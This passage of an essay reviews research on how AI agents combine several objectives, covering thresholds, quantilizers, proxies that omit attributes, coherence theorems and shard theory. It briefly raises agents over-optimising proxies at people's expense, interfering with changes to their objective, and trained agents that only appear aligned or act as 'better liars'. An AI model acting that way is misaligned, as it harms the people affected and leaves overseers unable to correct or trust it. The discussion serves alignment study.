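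If the agent averages first, all three plans meet the threshold and it can stop. But it then picks the unreliable machine, which uses the least energy and leaves the owner with no paperclips half the time. Most people would want the first plan, but the agent doesn't choose it under either version of the rule.

A designer could instead set a threshold on the probability of success. If any plan with at least a 95% chance of ten paperclips counts as good enough, the unreliable machine falls short of the threshold, and counting once beats building machines. A commenter in the reading group suggests something similar, with a required certainty of 89% to 95% and limits on computing time, energy and space, but adds that Bostrom considers very similar limits and still expects such an agent to be extremely difficult to constrain. A 95% threshold also gives the agent no reason to do better than 95%.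 Failing one time in twenty may be fine for paperclips, but a designer who wants much more certainty about people's safety has to accept much of the effort the agent would make without a threshold.

The agent that Dima and colleagues designed, which keeps its expected totals within a target region, doesn't need to check its work endlessly either, but it tolerates bad outcomes if others balance them in the average. They mention an alternative called a quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected return and picks at random from the top n% of some base distribution, such as the things a human worker might do. With n at 10, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A worker would almost never build machines to recount eleven paperclips, so the quantilizer is very unlikely to do so. However, it also rarely uses good plans that people would not have thought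 of.

Rules that add up utilities handle certainty better than strict priority does, because the value of the resources a check uses can outweigh its benefit. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent has a 10% doubt that it has succeeded, and each check halves the doubt but uses resources worth 0.001. The sixth check is worth about 0.0016 and the seventh about 0.0008, so the agent stops after six. If a more capable agent uses only 0.000001 per check, it makes 16 checks, but the total value of the resources used falls from 0.006 to 0.000016. Greater capability need not lead to more waste, as long as the scores include everything the checks use up. If a check uses something that no objective measures, that use doesn't lower the agent's score, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

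### Objectives left off the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when designers leave something they care about out of an agent's objective. In the paper's model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the agent a proxy, a utility function that includes only some of the attributes. The agent changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

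They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one did not, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and improve its score. This holds for any continuous proxy that always rises with each listed attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely difficult. The designers list only revenue and engagement. Suppose for illustration that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and wellbeing at 7, and that no attribute can fall below 0:

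| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Agent's score | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A weak agent that reached only the third row would look like a success, but a stronger one would continue and leave the designers worse off than when they started. The two listed objectives are equal in every row, so neither dominates the other. Replacing their sum with a sum of logarithms, their product or their minimum would lead to the same last row. Balancing the listed objectives can't protect diversity and wellbeing, because they have no weight.

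The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum for an omitted attribute must be low enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes overall utility below any given level. This always happens when utility and resource use both add up across attributes, raising an attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources, and each attribute has diminishing returns: as it rises, the utility gained per unit of resources falls, and its marginal utility approaches zero. The diminishing returns that make a concave rule appropriate therefore also help to make omitting an attribute harmful.

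The theorem covers sums of logarithms, power functions, MORE, ELA and SFELLA. ELA's utility levels off, but the agent will still sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. Maximin doesn't meet the theorem's exact conditions, because raising a better-served objective doesn't change the minimum. But the same reasoning applies, since the agent can use the resources freed by sacrificing the omitted attribute to raise all the listed objectives a little. Under strict priority, it can use them to raise the last objective.

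Thresholds offer some protection, because an agent that has met a threshold on every objective gains nothing by taking more from the omitted attributes. However, TLO leaves the last objective without a threshold. An agent that clips before averaging can still gain by making success more certain, so it keeps taking resources from the omitted attributes.

### Limiting impact and updating the objective

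Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which the agent must keep all omitted attributes constant. Any improvement in a suitable proxy is then a real improvement. In the example, however, diversity and wellbeing already use 98 of the 100 available units, and revenue and engagement are as high as the remaining two allow, so the agent can't do anything useful, even though a utility of 20 is attainable.

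Agents also have difficulty preserving attributes that nobody has listed. A commenter in the Bostrom reading group proposes telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual, and argues that an AI that couldn't understand the second part couldn't be relied on to understand "make ten paperclips" either. But an agent could understand both parts and still have no clear rule for what counts as a disturbance, since almost any action changes something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such restrictions to remain difficult to implement robustly.

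Their other remedy is for a human designer to keep updating the proxy. At each stage, the designer lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the gain in overall utility per unit of resources. At the start of the example, the designer should list revenue and engagement, which have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop the agent.

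This is guaranteed to help only if the agent doesn't waste resources, because an agent that destroyed diversity for no gain could do great damage before anyone reacted. Without that assumption, switching the agent off immediately gives the best guarantee. The agent must also change the world slowly relative to how often people check on it. If it went from the first row to the last between two checks, the designers would never see the improvement in the middle, so a faster agent needs more frequent checks. It also must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

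Combining the two remedies works best in the model. The agent trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while holding the others constant, and the designer keeps choosing new pairs until the process converges on the best possible state. In the example, the agent could raise revenue and lower diversity until both were at 5, then do the same with engagement and wellbeing. But the designer needs to know every attribute and how much it matters. The method can help a designer who knows this but can't put it all into one objective, though not one who has never thought of community wellbeing.

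*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a more general but weaker warning. It shows that any misspecification, however small, allows some proxy that is catastrophic to optimise, but not that every slightly wrong proxy is catastrophic. The paper describes the proxy in its proof as not particularly natural, and says the most natural proxies are likely to be well aligned when the allowed error is small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is harder to dismiss as contrived because, under their conditions, it applies to every proxy that leaves something out.

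### Harsanyi's theorem

Another worry is that a balanced agent is somehow inconsistent, and that a capable agent would remove the inconsistency and the balance along with it. The argument usually starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis uses in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

The theorem needs only two of the axioms in Pitis's impossibility result. The first is that each objective's preferences, and the overall preferences, amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. The second, Pareto indifference, is that plans equally good for every objective are equally good overall. Together, these axioms imply that the overall value of a plan is a weighted sum of the objectives' expected utilities, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.

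By Pareto indifference, a plan's overall value depends only on its expected utility for each objective. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two plans, the expected utility for each objective is the average of the two plans' expected utilities for that objective. The overall value must also be the average of the two plans' overall values. Only weighted sums, with or without an added constant, always preserve averages in this way.

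This sounds like a vindication of linear scalarization, but the theorem adds up utilities, and an objective's utility can be a concave function of the quantity produced. Suppose the agent produces a units for objective A and b units for objective B. The table compares taking square roots before averaging over outcomes with taking them afterwards:

| Option (a, b) | Square roots first, then average | Average first, then square roots |
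|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| (0, 10) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Coin toss between the two | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 |

In the middle column, each objective's utility is the square root of its quantity, and the agent maximises the sum of the expected utilities. This agent satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions and still prefers a balanced outcome. In the last column, each objective's utility is the quantity itself, and the agent applies a curve to the expected value of each. This agent values the coin toss more than either of its possible results, which an expected-utility maximiser never does.

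Other theorems derive curved rules, including sums of logarithms or powers, from different reasonable axioms. Pitis explains that these results don't contradict Harsanyi, because if the agent has to apply a curve to the objectives' values before adding them, those values can't have been expected utilities.

Coherence alone therefore gives an agent no reason to let one objective dominate. The axioms restrict how it treats lotteries, but they do not require its utility to be linear in paperclips or clean floors. An agent that applies logarithms or SFELLA to the totals in each outcome can be coherent, and becoming more capable gives it no reason to abandon the curve. The curve can still lead the agent to neglect an objective for long periods once the totals are large, and this is consistent with the axioms.

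Maximin and Nash welfare do conflict with the axioms when the agent applies them to expected returns. Strict priority also conflicts with them, because it violates the continuity axiom. Suppose plan X scores 0.9 on safety and 50 on the task, Y scores 0.9 and 10, and Z scores 0.8 and 50. An agent that gives safety strict priority prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Under the continuity axiom, it should still prefer X to Y when X carries some small enough risk of turning into Z. But the agent chooses Y however small the risk is, because any risk lowers X's expected safety below 0.9.

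### Agents that might revise their own preferences

An agent that breaks the axioms might change itself to satisfy them. Wentworth and Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* for agents with incomplete preferences, meaning agents that don't rank some pairs of options. One example is an agent that gives each of its objectives a veto. Wentworth had argued that such a committee of objectives could be stable, until Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him otherwise.

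In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive a series of offers to exchange it for one with a different topping. They accept only if both prefer the new one. The last column of the table adds the average of their utilities:

| Topping | John | David | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 4 |

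John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can do better by agreeing in advance that each will give up his veto. If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, this could leave one of them worse off. To avoid that, each can give up his veto only with a certain probability, chosen so that they expect to have anchovy as often as before. They then expect to have mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

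After the agreement, the pair ranks all five toppings in the same order as the average in the last column. Any weight on John between a third and two thirds would give the same order. The pair started with two vetoes and now chooses as if by a weighted sum. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that only a utility maximiser is stable.

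Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that others should make more rigorous. In their set-up, the two diners, John and David, ignore the future when they accept or reject an offer but plan ahead when they make the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could make sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. They also assume that both diners expect the same offers.

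The argument suggests that an agent with several objectives is more likely to lose its vetoes than the balance between its objectives. Neither side would accept an agreement that it expected to leave it worse off, so the combined utility has to give weight to both. But the agreement protects each objective only in expectation at the time of signing, whereas a veto protects it every time the agent acts. After signing, David can no longer block offers that turn out badly for him.

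### The case against coherence pressure

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley disputes the claim that capable agents must become utility maximisers. People often cite theorems to show that any other agent will pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley argues that none of the theorems shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, proves that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if it satisfies certain axioms, but doesn't prove that an agent loses anything by violating them. Dutch book arguments show that agents with inconsistent probabilities can lose money for certain, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

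In a money-pump argument, an agent makes a series of trades and ends up worse off. Suppose an agent can rank two outcomes only when one is at least as good as the other on every objective. It has no preference between (6, 4) and (4, 6), or between (4, 6) and (5, 4). It might swap (6, 4) for (4, 6), then that for (5, 4), and so lose one unit of the first objective without gaining any of the second.

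Thornley points out that the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up (6, 4), it would refuse (5, 4) and keep (4, 6). This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

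Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) takes the opposite view and defends completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. Thornley responds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Thornley also distinguishes what rationality requires from what a capable AI system will do.

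In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post, Thornley objects that they considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this objection with formal results and claims that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. A commenter replies that the proposal only moves the problem earlier, because the agent in effect decides at the outset how to complete its preferences.

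Wentworth and Lorell expect a more capable agent, which can plan ahead, to see the benefit of completing its preferences. Thornley argues that planning ahead allows the agent to avoid losses without changing its preferences. Both arguments show what an agent could do, but finding out which of these policies agents tend to learn would take evidence from training.

Garrabrant, who defends geometric averaging, accepts that it conflicts with the axioms and rejects one of them, independence. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y should still prefer X when there is some chance that it will get Z instead of either. Garrabrant's counterexample is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a job he would love in California. They agree to move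 there if he gets it, and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

Multiplying expected utilities can produce this choice. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| California | 4 | 12 | 48 |

Boston beats Atlanta when they are the only options. With an 80% chance of California and Atlanta as the fallback, Alice gets 4.4 and Bob gets 10.2, a product of about 44.9. With Boston as the fallback, they get 4 and 10.8, a product of 43.2. Atlanta is now better because Bob already does so well in California.

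Garrabrant says that if someone offered to let this couple switch to Boston for a penny after Bob fails to get the job, they would refuse, because they chose a fair policy in advance and intend to follow it. Sticking to the plan protects such an agent from exploitation, but it also creates a problem for the designer. Just as Bob's expected gain in California justifies giving him less in Atlanta, an agent could neglect an objective in the real world because it would have served that objective well in a world that didn't occur.

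A little evidence suggests that language models are becoming coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, though they sometimes show unappealing goals. The paper concludes that a model can satisfy the axioms and still pursue the wrong objectives. By the same reasoning, a coherent model could have balanced or lopsided goals.

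### Values that differ from the reward

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a neural network trained with its designer's rule as the reward may not pursue that rule. Suppose a household robot trains with equally weighted logarithms of its cleaning and watering scores, in houses that all have clean floors and dry plants. Watering the plants always earns the most reward, so a robot that learned to balance the two goals would behave the same in training as one that learned only to water plants. In a house with dirty floors and soaked plants, the second robot would still water the plants.

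Training in houses with many imbalances would expose this particular mistake. But training can't cover every situation, and a more capable robot is likely to meet or create more situations its training didn't include.

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how several values might develop during training. Quintin Pope, a leading researcher in the area, discusses it on the podcast AXRP (2023). In this theory, a trained agent has many shards, which influence its decisions when particular situations activate them. A person may have one shard for eating ice cream and another for looking after friends. If advanced AI systems turn out like this, they may have several values without anyone having written a rule for combining them. The balance between those values would then depend on how strong the shards are and how they interact, and the designer's formula would affect it only indirectly.

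Alex Turner, another proponent, has described how one might train an AI to care about diamonds. The AI would work through increasingly difficult tasks, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, and would get a diamond and a reward at the end of each. Turner expects it to develop other shards too, but hopes the diamond shard would be strong.

Soares objects to this plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argues that tasks that demand real thinking would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also care about glittering things, or about being near diamonds. His deeper concern is that once the AI can reflect on its values and revise them, the outcome would depend heavily on how it resolves conflicts between them, and the value that starts out strongest may not win.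 For example, a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet endorse the unease on reflection.

Turner replies that an AI that mainly cares about diamonds would reject any revision it expects to lead to fewer diamonds. He also distinguishes values that oppose each other, such as kindness and contempt for outsiders, from values that merely compete for resources. An AI can serve competing values by dividing resources between them. If it wanted both diamonds and staples, for example, it might make each from the kind of comet whose material suited it better. Turner still calls Soares's concern a live worry.

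Trade of this kind would preserve several values, but some could end up with only a small share. A commenter in the same discussion suggests that one or very few shards would prevail, those most closely tied to the AI's reflective thinking. A drive to do science or gain power would have an advantage because it is already involved in planning. Values that work more like an urge for ice cream would look to the AI like arbitrary habits to plan around. If this is right, safety constraints could be at particular risk, since training might add them as reactions to specific situations rather than as part of the AI's planning.

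Another commenter treats reflection as one more situation to train for. Developers could prompt the AI to reflect and reward it when it concludes that it should make more diamonds. It is unclear how much the values the AI learns in mazes would influence its reflection. Rewarding this conclusion might teach the AI only to state it.

The commenters also argue about whether human evolution supports Soares. Natural selection favours having descendants, but people evolved many separate drives, such as sex, curiosity and protecting children. Some point out that people in richer and more educated societies have fewer children, and that contraception lets them satisfy one drive without serving the others. This looks like one objective mattering less as capability grows. Others respond that most people still have children, so the original goal has not disappeared. Both observations are compatible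 with a value surviving while its influence shrinks. The comparison is only suggestive, because education and income affect family size in many ways, and developers can observe and adjust training in a way that evolution cannot.

### The missing experiment

None of the works on these arguments reports an experiment that makes an agent more capable while keeping its aggregation rule fixed. Smith and colleagues made gold more plentiful for agents using SFELLA and MORE, but this changed the environment, not the agents' ability to learn and plan. Liu and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on the same rewards, but they did so to compare normalisation methods, and the models also differed in how well they could solve the problems before training.

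A small version of the missing experiment seems feasible. Researchers could give an agent a fixed rule for combining its objectives, such as a sum of logarithms, and have it plan 1, 5, 20 or 100 steps ahead in a gridworld with a known best policy. The gridworld should contain a strategy that scores highly on one objective but that only an agent planning far ahead can find. This strategy should also use up some quantity that isn't among the agent's objectives. They could then measure the agent's score on each objective at each planning depth, and how much of that quantity is left.

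Such a test would not show how learned values differ from rewards, because a planner pursues its formula directly. To study that difference, a commenter in the shard-theory discussion suggests training a very large number of agents with slightly different rewards. Some would learn to care about several things at once, such as diamonds, bananas and chairs, and researchers could try deleting individual shards or freezing some while training others. If researchers used the results to choose better rewards, the commenter warns, agents that seem to have better values may just be better liars, so the method would need reliable tools for examining what the agents have learned.
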